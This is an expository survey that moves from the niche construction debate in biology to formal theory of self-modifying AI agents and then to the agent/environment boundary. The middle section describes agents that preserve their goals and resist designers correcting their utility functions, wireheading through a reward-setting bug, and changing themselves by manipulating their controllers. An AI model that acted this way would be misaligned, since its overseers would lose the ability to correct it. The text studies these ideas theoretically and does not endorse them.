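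His main examples are the delays in the two-gene models and later work on organisms whose constructions benefit distant descendants. The sceptics accept that the approach may have drawn attention to neglected subjects, but they reply that anyone can produce new results by modelling a subject that nobody has studied. Nothing in standard theory prevented biologists from studying the long-term effects of beaver dams.

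It is hard to decide who is right about this, because nobody knows what biologists would have studied if the term had never existed. The advocates have a fair case that the term helped. But a research programme's usefulness is weak evidence that its subject is a separate cause, since a good metaphor can also lead to good experiments.

### Why the same evidence persuades only one side

Evolution by natural selection requires variation between organisms, differences in fitness between the variants, and inheritance. In *Niche Construction and Conceptual Change in Evolutionary Biology*, Uller and Helanterä (2017) argue that the dispute has lasted because the two sides disagree about whether the processes behind these three conditions work independently.

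They compare standard evolutionary theory to three people painting a house, each with separate instructions. One buys the paint, another mixes it, and the third applies it. The buyer's choice affects the colour of the house but not how the painter works. Similarly, in standard theory, mutations arise regardless of whether they will be useful, selection favours some of the resulting organisms, and inheritance passes on their genes by the same rules whichever ones survive.

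The sceptics' conclusion follows naturally from this assumption. If niche construction keeps benefiting organisms over many generations, something must preserve the ability to do it, and only genes that selection has favoured can do so. Uller and Helanterä note that the two-gene models make the same assumption. These models show that feedback through the environment can change the course of evolution, but they give no reason to abandon the standard picture of how variation, fitness and inheritance fit together.

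Uller and Helanterä illustrate a possible alternative with the pale mice that live on sand dunes in Florida. A change to a single letter of DNA makes the mice pale, which makes them harder for predators to see on sand. The standard account works well for coat colour but less well for the match between the mice and their surroundings. A mouse cannot change its coat, but it can move to paler ground, become more cautious, or build a safer nest and raise cautious young. It may learn some of this from narrow escapes. Its experience then affects both how it behaves and how much a pale coat helps it, so the causes of variation and the causes of fitness become hard to separate.

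A defender of standard theory can accept all this and reply that only genes are copied accurately enough to matter in the long run. Uller and Helanterä answer that inheritance can also mean whatever reliably recurs in each generation. When researchers had great tits raise blue tit chicks and vice versa, they found that young birds learn some of their species' feeding habits by imitating their parents. Such a habit may recur for many generations without depending on genes alone.

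No single observation is likely to force either side to give up its assumption. Even the earthworm's kidneys do not refute standard theory, because its defenders can say that worms burrowed before they lived on land and that this happened to make the move possible, much as a large body happens to help a mammal that moves somewhere cold. Uller and Helanterä therefore suggest judging the newer approach by whether it raises fruitful questions and predicts things that would otherwise be surprising. Supporters of the newer approach still have to show, by that standard, that giving up the assumption of independence leads to better research than keeping it.

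### Whether selection and construction can cause each other

In the 2010s niche construction became part of a wider proposal called the extended evolutionary synthesis, which would give more weight to how organisms develop and behave. One of its central ideas is reciprocal causation, in which organisms and their environments, or the processes connecting them, cause each other.

Hazelwood (2023), in *An Emerging Dilemma for Reciprocal Causation*, separates a weak version of this idea from a strong one. The weak version, which nobody denies, is that organisms and their environments affect each other, as when someone builds a fire and it warms them. The strong version is that the processes of niche construction and natural selection cause each other. Hazelwood argues that the strong version fails under any view of what natural selection is.

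Hazelwood thinks niche construction is a part of natural selection and not a cause of it. If selection is a process in whole populations that arises from what individuals do as they eat, mate, build and die, then building is one of the activities that make up selection, and a part does not cause the whole it belongs to. In the same way, the average energy of the molecules in a gas does not cause the gas's temperature. Hazelwood thinks niche construction also fails a test from the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that two things can be cause and effect only if each can be set independently of the other. Low-density cholesterol fails this test as a cause of total cholesterol, because nobody can change a patient's low-density cholesterol while keeping both the high-density and the total cholesterol the same.

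Some philosophers deny that natural selection is a population-level process of this kind and regard it as only a statistical summary of many births and deaths. If they are right, selection causes nothing, so it cannot be half of a causal loop. Others hold that selection is a real cause but acts on individuals. Hazelwood acknowledges that this view looks compatible with reciprocal causation, but concludes that it does not support the strong version either.

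Hazelwood accepts that a dam built today can cause genetic change later through natural selection, and that niche construction therefore counts as an evolutionary process. If Hazelwood's argument is correct, the advocates would have to give up only the claim that niche construction and selection cause each other.

Long delays may also be a problem for the argument that building is part of selection. Laland and colleagues mention bog mosses whose peat can last for hundreds or thousands of years after the moss dies. Because moss that died centuries ago is not among the organisms now living and dying on the bog, its growth looks much more like an earlier cause of selection there than a part of it.

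Haddad argues in *The Scope of Reciprocal Causation* (2024) that both theories include reciprocal causation, so it is a mistake to argue over which one does. Standard theory has long covered cases in which a rare variant has an advantage because it is rare, and loses that advantage as it spreads. In Haddad's view, the two sides use the idea in explanations of different scope. Standard explanations usually cover whole populations over many generations and apply quite generally. Supporters of the extended synthesis concentrate on how individuals or lineages develop in particular surroundings, over shorter periods and in more detail. An explanation of how living beside a pond affects a young beaver's development need not compete with an explanation of how dam-building genes spread.

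The difference in timescale helps explain why the two sides so often talk past each other, but it does not fully separate them. Haddad notes that most models of niche construction are models of populations. The two-gene models follow gene frequencies over many generations, as standard models do, so timescale cannot explain the dispute over them. Haddad adds that the extended synthesis nevertheless emphasizes development. The paper concludes that this emphasis can produce valuable research, but that it is unclear whether it justifies a major revision of evolutionary theory.

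### Establishing that niche construction has occurred

Some biologists have tried to make the idea easier to test. Matthews, De Meester and colleagues, in *Under Niche Construction* (2014), propose three criteria:

1. An organism must significantly change environmental conditions.
2. The change must alter the selection pressures on some organism, which may be the one that made it or another.
3. The affected population must evolve in response.

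The first two criteria establish that niche construction has occurred, and the third that it has led to evolution. The reference page *The niche construction perspective* adds that the evolutionary response must be detectable and that the change to the environment must have caused it.

Dairy farming does well on all three criteria, but nobody has shown that the cream-drinking British tits meet the second or third. The criteria also resolve much of the complaint about breadth, since a hoof print that affects no organism's fitness fails the second. The third will often be the hardest to meet because other influences, such as rainfall in the yam farmers' case, can hide or mimic the effects of what organisms do.

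*How Individualized Niches Arise* (Trappes et al., 2022) distinguishes three ways an individual can alter the match between itself and its environment. It can change the environment (niche construction), select a different one (niche choice), or adjust its own traits to suit the environment it has (niche conformance). A dune mouse constructs its niche when it builds a safer nest, chooses it when it moves to paler sand, and conforms to it when it becomes more cautious after an attack. Under the 2003 book's definition, both the nest-building and the move would count as niche construction.

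The narrower terms make it easier to see what has changed. Construction alters a place, which other organisms may then inherit. Choice may leave the place as it was, and conformance changes the organism. All three can solve the same problem, so a biologist who looked only for altered environments, or only for altered organisms, could miss how an animal came to suit its surroundings.

### Three questions that the dispute runs together

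Much of the argument is easier to follow if three questions are kept separate: whether feedback through the environment matters, whether existing theory can describe it, and whether it should have its own category.

There is little general disagreement left about whether niche construction matters. Laland (2017) describes it as widely accepted that niche construction occurs and that it can modify natural selection. How much it matters depends on the species and trait. Biologists can investigate this with criteria like those of Matthews and colleagues, but a strong effect in one species is little evidence of a strong effect in another.

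Both sides of the joint paper say that existing theory can describe the feedback. The advocate adds that some of the resulting explanations are unsatisfactory because they leave out what started the change. This objection concerns which causes biologists choose to emphasise. It is fair in the case of lactose tolerance, but it does not identify anything that standard theory cannot represent.

Researchers still disagree about whether niche construction is a separate evolutionary cause. The disagreement depends partly on whether "evolutionary process" means something that changes gene frequencies directly or anything that reliably steers selection, and partly on whether variation, fitness and inheritance can be treated as independent. More examples of beavers and earthworms are unlikely to settle either question. Similarly, an agent's designer could agree that notes and tools affect the agent's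 later conduct without classifying them as part of the agent.

Biologists can also take feedback between organisms and their environments seriously without accepting niche construction as a separate cause. Uller and Helanterä point to research on eco-evolutionary dynamics, in which biologists measure and model how evolving populations and their environments affect each other. These biologists work mostly within standard genetic theory, and some of the field's major reviews never use the term "niche construction".

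## Proofs about agents that can rewrite themselves, 2008–2020

An agent that can edit its own program can choose how its later versions will behave, so theorists can ask which edits it would make, given its current goal. An influential answer from 2008 is that it would improve almost anything about itself but would not change its goal. Researchers later proved versions of this claim for agents that meet certain conditions.

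### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to try to understand and improve themselves and to protect their utility functions, unless their designers counteract these tendencies.

As Omohundro explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, an agent that makes its algorithms more efficient will do better at everything from then on, but one that slightly changes its goal by mistake may work against its present goal for just as long. Suppose an arsonist offers to turn an agent that loves books into one that burns them. The agent refuses, because it can predict what it would do after the change, and that future is terrible by its present goal. In Omohundro's words, the best way "to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility ...". The agent keeps its utility function because a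 later version with the same goal is more likely to achieve that goal, and it need not value the function for its own sake.

Omohundro expects an agent that can rewrite itself to state its goals explicitly, even if its designers left them implicit in a complicated algorithm. Later versions will want to edit themselves too, and they can hardly protect a goal they can't identify.

He allows three exceptions, which all arise because an agent has to store its utility function somewhere physical:

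- An agent might want its stored utility function to have the value zero, and could then get what it wants only by overwriting the function.
- An agent short of storage might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use.
- An agent that faces threats might give itself a taste for revenge, even costly revenge, and let others see this so that they leave it alone.

Omohundro also doubts that locking a capable agent's code would stop it from improving itself. The agent might build a second agent to do the computations it cannot do itself, or write a new layer of instructions on top of the locked code and follow those. The agent in the sealed workshop could write a program in its notes file and carry it out line by line. Its code would stay the same, but the notes would determine what it did. If an agent has reason to be careful about the goal in its code, it has the same reason to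 be careful about the goal of a helper or of a program in its notes.

### Whether there is a fixed goal to protect

The argument assumes that the agent has a lasting goal. Omohundro supports this assumption with a theorem from economics, which says that an agent can lose resources for nothing if it does not act as if it maximizes some utility function. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend a lot of money on travel and end up where they started. An agent that examined itself would notice such a weakness and remove it.

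But preferences can be consistent at every moment and still change over the years. A person who wanted to live in Memphis at twenty and in Chicago at forty need not have had circular preferences at either age. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2022) objects that writers on AI risk often assume a system will have a single permanent goal that directs all its abilities and that nothing inside it can alter. Humans became far more capable than other apes without this structure, and they often welcome changes in their goals. Nostalgebraist accepts that an agent with a fixed goal would protect it, but points out that this does not explain how the agent came to have a fixed goal.

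One possible reply is that an agent with shifting goals has a reason to stop them shifting. Suppose an agent wants to make pins in odd weeks and bolts in even weeks. In a pin week, it would do best to turn itself into a permanent pin-maker before the bolt week arrives. This reasoning could make goals more stable over time, though the argument doesn't show which goal would last. It also works only if, in a pin week, the agent cares how many pins exist in later weeks. An agent that cared only about the current week's pins would have no reason to change itself.

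### Three ways to value an edit

Everitt and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument. In their model, each action has one part that affects the world and another that picks the agent's next policy or utility function. If the agent picks a new utility function, it then follows the policy that is best by that function. They assume that the agent can make any edit at any time. This exaggerates what real agents can do, but a proof that such an agent will not harm itself also covers agents with fewer options.

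To choose between actions, an agent works out what each is worth:

value of an action = expected utility of this step + γ × value of what follows

For an agent that cannot change, this formula is unambiguous. For one that can, somebody has to specify which utility function scores the later steps and which policy the agent expects to follow in them. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by how they settle this:

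- A **hedonistic** agent scores each step with the utility function that its edits will have given it by then.
- An **ignorant** agent scores everything with its present utility function and expects to go on following its present policy, even if it has just replaced it.
- A **realistic** agent also scores everything with its present utility function, but expects to follow the policy it has just picked.

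Designers can easily build in this kind of ignorance by accident. Many use a dualistic model, in which the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations. An agent built on that model cannot represent an action that changes the agent itself, so it will typically be ignorant.

### The same workshop under each rule

Suppose somebody has unsealed the workshop agent's code. Each step is a day, γ is 0.9, and the agent's current policy yields a utility of 0.7 a day. Keeping that policy forever is worth 0.7 / (1 − 0.9), or 7.

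The agent could delete the routine that makes it inspect finished pins. This would free enough time to finish a rush order today, for a utility of 0.9, but bad pins would reach customers and the agent's utility would be only 0.4 a day from tomorrow. It could instead replace its utility function with one that gives every possible history a score of 1.

| Agent | Edit on offer | Value the agent calculates | Choice |
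|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Delete the inspection routine | 0.9 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.5 | Refuses, since 4.5 is less than 7 |
| Ignorant | Delete the inspection routine | 0.9 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.2 | Accepts, since 7.2 is more than 7 |
| Hedonistic | Score everything 1 | 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 | Accepts, since 10 is more than 7 |

The ignorant agent values good pins as much as the realistic one does. But it expects to keep inspecting pins after deleting the routine that makes it inspect them, so it gets 4.5 instead of the 7.2 it expected. The hedonistic agent gets its 10, but it may achieve nothing by its original standard because it no longer has a reason to make pins.

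The rush order example goes slightly beyond the model of Everitt and colleagues. Their agent can combine any action on the world with any edit to itself, so it could finish the rush order and keep its inspection routine. If the edit brought no bonus, the ignorant agent would value both options at 7 and have no preference. The realistic agent would value the edit at 4.3 and still refuse it.

### What the three theorems prove

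Theorem 14 shows that, for a hedonistic agent, any policy that always chooses the utility function scoring everything 1 is optimal, whatever the agent does in the world. No step can score more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and this policy reaches that total. The result still holds if the agent correctly predicts its own later behaviour, so better foresight would not solve the problem.

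Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, the agent can type a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. A hedonistic agent would use the command. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to keep receiving that utility, and it could be hard to stop.

Theorem 15 shows that ignorant agents are indifferent to self-modification. The proof compares two policies that differ only in the edit they make at one point. An ignorant agent predicts the future as if its present policy will continue, so it predicts the same future for both and values them equally. It may therefore edit itself at any time or never, and its calculation gives it no reason to avoid an edit that ruins it.

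Theorem 16 is the formal version of Omohundro's claim. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, then at every later step the policy it has by then will choose an action that is as good, by the original utility function, as the one the original policy would have chosen. The proof goes one step at a time:

1. The agent's first policy is optimal by assumption.
2. Suppose that the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a next policy that would act badly after some possible observation.
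3. The model gives every observation some chance of occurring, so this flaw lowers the expected value of picking that policy.
4. The agent could have picked its original policy, which lacks the flaw and is worth more. An agent that acts optimally therefore won't pick the flawed one, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

The theorem allows some edits, such as a realistic agent rewriting its code to run faster, provided that it acts just as well afterwards. Its designers also do not need to add a penalty for self-modification to its utility function. Such a penalty might have discouraged useful edits too.

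The guarantee covers only situations the agent's own choices can lead to. A later policy might contain terrible instructions for what to do after pulling a lever that the agent will never pull. The instructions are harmless while the lever stays unpulled, but a fault in the machinery could pull it, and the theorem does not cover what would happen then.

Preserving a goal also has drawbacks if the goal is wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly written utility function. If the designers intend the agent to learn better values by updating that function, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn.

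### When the world reacts to an edit

Theorem 16 assumes what Everitt and colleagues call modification independence, which means that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about what it will observe depend on its edits to itself. The workshop agent must therefore expect the same observations from the same actions on the world, whether or not it has rewritten itself. They consider this reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity, so that nothing in the environment responds to changes inside the agent.

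Edits to real machines often have side effects that the model leaves out. A customer might read the agent's code before placing an order, or an edited program might draw more power and trip a fuse. The theorem's assumptions also exclude Omohundro's exceptions, so it does not show that they never occur. An agent that wants its stored utility function to have the value zero has a goal that refers to its own edits. The agent that saves storage benefits from the edit itself. The agent that adopts a taste for revenge does so because others will see the change and treat it differently.

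In the chess example, the theorem shows that a realistic agent will not use the command that resets its utility function. It does not show that the agent will leave the chessboard program alone, although from the designer's point of view either trick would ruin the agent's chess. The theorem rules out only the trick that changes the agent, so it would not protect a notes file kept outside the agent either.

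### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Omohundro presents preserving one's goals as a matter of choosing suitable means to one's ends. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that means-end rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. For example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, and on the second day she leaves the wall half painted. By then she no longer wants it blue, so she is not neglecting the means to any goal she has.

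A critic in an online discussion of the paper replies that Marian makes her mistake on the first day. When she decides not to press the button, she still wants a blue wall and knows that keeping this goal is a necessary means to getting one. Southan accepts that keeping a goal is usually useful, but maintains that giving one up breaks no rule of instrumental rationality, because once an agent has dropped a goal, not achieving it no longer counts as failing at one of the agent's own goals.

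The definitions of Everitt and colleagues help clarify the disagreement. A realistic Marian would score the second day by the goal she has on the first, and would press the button. A hedonistic agent would score each day by that day's goal, and would see no loss in giving up its current one. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the paper was in effect describing hedonistic agents, but Southan rejected this because the paper does not predict that agents will change their goals.

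The critic seems right about any agent that plans ahead in the ordinary way. Someone who buys paint on Monday for Tuesday's work is already judging Tuesday by Monday's goal. Still, the paper identifies a premise Omohundro's argument needs, which is that the agent judges the future by its present goal. That premise also applies to changes outside the agent. If Marian expected to forget about the wall instead of ceasing to care about it, the same reasoning would lead her to leave a note on the ladder.

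### Agents that choose slightly badly

Theorem 16 also assumes an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the rest of the model and asked what happens if the agent makes small errors. They call an agent an ε-optimizer if its choice is worth at most ε less than the best choice available. When such an agent can rewrite itself, its small error at the start can grow into a large loss later. At step t, the expected loss can be as much as:

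min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

The loss is the utility that the agent's original policy would achieve from step t onwards, minus what the policy it has by then would achieve. Because of discounting, a loss of 1 at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) when viewed from the first step, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε at the start may accept a plan that loses ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. The formula's other term caps the loss, because no agent can lose more than all the utility that remains.

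With an ε of 0.01 and a γ of 0.9, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 by step 23 and about 1 by step 45. It reaches the maximum of 10 by step 67.

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. With these numbers, it replaces its policy every day, works perfectly for 66 days and does nothing useful after that. By day 67 it has lost all the value it could still have earned, but measured from the first day, that value is only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or just under 0.01, so the plan falls within the agent's margin of error.

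Somebody who truly cared so little about the distant future would have no reason to object. But designers often use discounting to make the calculations manageable, even though they want the agent to work well indefinitely, so the result is a warning to them.

Tětek and colleagues describe a worst case and do not claim that most such agents would decline like this. Their contrast with agents that cannot rewrite themselves also depends on the assumption that those agents stay within ε of the best choice in every situation, presumably because their decision procedure never changes. But a fixed program could also be written to work for 66 days and then stop, and on the first day it would look just as good.

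Discounting can hide damage to the surroundings in the same way. Suppose the workshop agent skips some maintenance, causing the lathe to break beyond repair on day 67. Discounted to the first day, the loss is again just under 0.01, so the agent might accept it. But the measure that Tětek and colleagues use would not count this loss, because it compares two policies in the same surroundings, and the original policy could not make pins with a broken lathe either. An owner who wanted to guard against slow decline would need to judge both the lathe and the code by how they would perform on day 67.

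### Errors that do not grow

Tětek and colleagues found that mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in one respect. If an agent always chooses perfectly, but by a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at each step, it never loses more than 2ε/(1−γ), however long it runs. With the numbers above, that limit is 0.2. For example, the true utility function might score one action 1 and another 0.98, while the agent's function scores both 0.99. The agent may then choose the worse action every time and lose 0.02 a step.

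The agent protects its slightly wrong utility function, as Theorem 16 predicts. Each later version pursues that same function perfectly, so the original error stays the same size and the loss does not grow. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs about its environment is in a similar position. If each of its predictions is off by up to one percentage point, the bound on its loss is about 1.65.

Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that discount the future too heavily, whose loss can be large even if it is constant. Suppose that the right discount factor γ is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9, and that it can have either full utility for seven steps and none afterwards, or none for seven steps and full utility afterwards. The agent values the first option at 5.2 and the second at 4.8, so it chooses the first. With the right γ, the first is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2. Goal preservation would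 not help this agent, because each later version would discount the future just as heavily.

### Why an agent might decline to improve itself

Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that knew it made errors would be more reluctant to edit itself. They are not sure the knowledge would help, because the agent could make the same kind of error when thinking about its errors.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, is more confident that agents would hold back from improving themselves. Omohundro had expected that capable agents would almost inevitably seek self-improvement. Salib argues that a more capable successor threatens its maker for the same reasons that a powerful AI might threaten people. The successor may have the wrong goal, and it may acquire resources or defend itself at its maker's expense.

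Copying a goal exactly might not preserve it. Suppose an agent's utility function counts only the paperclips the agent itself makes. If the agent copies this function word for word into a more capable successor, the successor will count only its own paperclips and compete with its maker for steel. The goal has changed, even though the code is the same, because "itself" now refers to the successor. An agent could avoid this problem by having both systems serve one shared function, or by improving its own code instead of building a separate successor. Salib argues that most of the difficulty remains even then.

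On this account, what an agent does depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise that an improved version might not share its goal, and to make sure that it does. An agent that can only improve itself will do so without seeing the danger, much like the ignorant agent in the model of Everitt and colleagues. An agent that also sees the danger has reason to wait until it can make sure the improved version shares its goal. Salib thinks that most agents able to improve themselves would see the danger first.

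How long a realistic agent would wait depends on the odds and the stakes. Suppose an upgrade in the workshop would, from tomorrow, raise the agent's utility from 0.7 a day to 0.9 if it worked, and reduce it to 0 if it corrupted the goal. A successful upgrade is worth 8.8 and a failed one 0.7, while doing nothing is worth 7. The agent should upgrade only if it is at least 78 per cent sure that its goal will survive. A larger improvement would justify a bigger risk, so Salib's argument gives an agent reason to be cautious but not to refuse every upgrade.

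Theorem 16 avoids this problem by assuming that the agent knows what each edit will do to it. Everitt and colleagues say future work should drop this assumption and study an agent that has to learn the consequences of its edits.

### Changing oneself indirectly

Tětek and colleagues use "self-modification" more broadly in their introduction than in their mathematics. They write that an agent might change itself indirectly by manipulating the person who controls it, influencing the development of a later AI, or exploiting bugs and the physical limits of its hardware. They suspect that an agent with enough knowledge and time could achieve a lot even by weak indirect means.

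Their model has special actions that pick the agent's next policy, and everything else the agent does affects only the world. If the workshop agent persuaded its owner to install a new program, its policy would change just as it would if the agent had edited the code, but the model cannot represent this as something the agent did to itself. Everitt and colleagues likewise consider only changes that an agent makes to its own utility function, not changes that others make to it.

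Tětek and colleagues explain that they kept the dualistic model because nobody had yet developed an adequate theory of embedded agents, which are part of the world they act on. For such agents, it may not even be possible to define which actions count as self-modification.

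## Where to draw the line between agent and environment, 1998–2026

We can apply a theorem about self-modification only after deciding what counts as part of the agent. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades over the same question about people, who also keep notes and depend on tools.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, compare two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in it and walks there too.

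Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, because the address was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to the wrong street, and on their account his belief differs from Otto's only because the notebooks differ.

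They do not count everything a person looks up as a belief. Four features make Otto's case a clear one:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when the information in it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

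Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a person must have accepted something in the past to believe it now, because people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They also ask, without answering, whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook. He would presumably act on the forged entry as readily as on any other, though he had never accepted it.

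The workshop agent's notes file is much like Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with their person. Someone who applied this view to the workshop would regard an edit to the notes as an edit to the agent.

### Whether depending on a thing makes it part of the mind

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that this kind of argument commits a "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of concluding that an object is part of the thinking because a thinker interacts closely with it. They joke that, by this reasoning, a pencil could think that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The workshop agent likewise depends on a power station, but few people would call the station part of the agent.

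They also hold that thinking involves "nonderived content", which means roughly that a thought, unlike ink on paper, does not get its meaning from convention. The marks in Otto's notebook mean "53rd Street" only because people agree on how to write numbers.

The charge of fallacy is fair against any argument that relies on dependence alone. But Clark and Chalmers also require the notebook to play the role of a memory, and their conditions would exclude the pencil and the power station. Philosophers still dispute whether playing that role is enough to make an entry a belief. The answer matters less for goal stability than it may seem, because the wrong address in his notebook sends Otto's twin to the wrong street whether or not the entry is a belief.

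The philosopher Jakob Hohwy hoped to find the mind's boundary using a statistical concept, the Markov blanket. A system's Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates it from everything else, so that anyone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the system from what lies beyond it. Hohwy places the mind's blanket at the senses and the nerves that drive the muscles. Clark (2017), in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, replies that living things have many blankets, some nested inside others, and that these change over time. Which blanket a theorist emphasises depends on what they want to explain.

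### Agents that run inside their environment

The standard models in artificial intelligence theory put the whole agent outside the world. The best-known example is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI assumes nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating the player.

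No real program is in this position. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of safe AI, Laurent Orseau pointed out that any agent running on a computer is part of the world and is computed by it (*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*). Orseau and Ring had already turned this observation into a model in two stages in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012).

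In the first stage, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment returns the policy the agent will actually have, which may be different. An environment that can read the agent's code can withhold reward from one particular agent and give it to all others. So no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment.

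In the second stage, the environment also does the agent's computing. The value of a history is then:

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here πₜ is the contents of the agent's stretch of memory at step t, and ρ is the probability that the environment will put those contents there. The utility function u scores the sequence so far, γₜ is the weight of step t, and Σ adds up the results for all possible contents. The formula has no separate terms for actions and observations. The designers, who are also part of the environment, choose only the starting program, π₁.

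Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their eight neighbours. The agent starts as a patch of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern in the patch, its "heart", survives. The patch may drift across the grid, and the boundary between agent and environment "may quickly blur or disappear". The utility function that defines the best starting patch need not appear inside it, so an agent of this kind might have no stored goal to protect. Wyeth and Hutter think the model probably captures every problem of being part of the world, but doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

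Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* makes a similar point without equations. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she wants to change. Alexei can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging, since no move in the game affects his brain. Emmy cannot, because she is made of the same stuff as her surroundings, and whatever can alter them may be able to alter her. She also has no fixed channels for input and output, and she is too small to hold a full model of her world. If the world contains an exact copy of her, it is unclear whether she should think of herself as controlling one body or two.

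An agent inside its world can still have an exact boundary in some cases. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) consider a program running in a world like the Game of Life, with separate cells for its input, output and internal state. They prove that if the input cells are the only cells outside the internal state that affect it over a fixed number of steps, the program is equivalent to a policy with a memory, acting on an environment it can only partly observe. The workshop agent's sealed code could meet this condition, with its camera as the input. If the notes file counted as internal state, however, the condition would fail as soon as a customer could write in the file without passing in front of the camera.

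### What changes when the line moves

Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the picture on the screen before they process it. An engineer can regard the shrinking as the agent's first step or as part of the game, and the program runs the same way either way. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the choice still changes basic quantities in the theory, including the value function, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from each situation onwards.

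Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and one possible action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner cannot tell A from B. Treating this limitation as part of the agent gives an environment with two situations, valued at 1 and 0, while treating it as part of the environment gives a single situation valued at 0.5. The learner estimates 0.5 either way. A standard theorem guarantees it an average reward of at least 0.5 when the limitation is part of the environment, but only −0.5 when it is part of the agent. The second bound is uninformative because the reward cannot be negative.

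Moving the line can also change which policy is best, because it changes what information a policy may use. A claim that a policy is optimal therefore depends on where the line is drawn. But moving the line doesn't change the average reward that a fixed policy earns from the start of the task, or how many good pins the workshop will turn out under a given program. Anyone can measure the average reward by running the program many times, without deciding where the agent ends.

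In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that even whether something is an agent depends on choices like this. They start from a common definition, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal, and argue that each of these properties depends on a choice the observer makes. For example, an observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of doing so. To rule this out, the observer needs a principle about which goals are worth attributing, and the thermostat itself does not determine one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) adds that tests for inferring goals from behaviour have conceptual and technical problems.

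Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and say a formal proof is still to come. They make a good case that calling something an agent requires stating a frame, but this doesn't show that the facts about the machine depend on the frame. For example, two observers who disagree about whether the thermostat has a goal can still agree on how warm the room will be tomorrow.

### Goals as events that an agent expects to bring about

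A 2026 proposal defines goals so that they depend directly on the boundary between agent and environment. On this view, an embedded agent divides the world into itself, everything else, and the actions and observations that connect them. Its goals are the events in its model of itself that are likely, but only if it acts to make them happen. The workshop agent expects a hundred good pins by Friday and knows there will be none unless it makes them, so the pins are a goal. It also expects the sun to set on Friday, but the sunset is not a goal because the agent would expect it whatever it did.

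Under a literal reading of this definition, a change to the world can change an agent's goals. Suppose the agent installs an automatic lathe that will make the pins unaided. The pins will now probably be made whatever the agent does, so they are no longer a goal. If all the steel disappears instead, the pins also stop being a goal, because the agent no longer expects them to be made. Whether the pins are a goal also depends on where the line between agent and environment is drawn. If the automatic lathe counts as part of the agent, its cuts are the agent's actions, and the pins are a goal again.

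None of this shows the agent has stopped wanting pins. If the automatic lathe broke down, the agent would presumably go back to making them by hand. The definition seems to describe what an agent currently has to work for, which changes as easily as the cyclist's need for a pump. One could repair the definition by asking which events the agent would bring about across many circumstances, but then installing a lathe would not change the goal.

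In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo suggests thinking of a goal as a model of how the agent wants the world to be, separate from its model of how the world is. The automatic lathe changes only the agent's model of how the world is. Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate", and it leaves open what would happen if the agent stored the first model in a notes file.

### Two descriptions of one notes file

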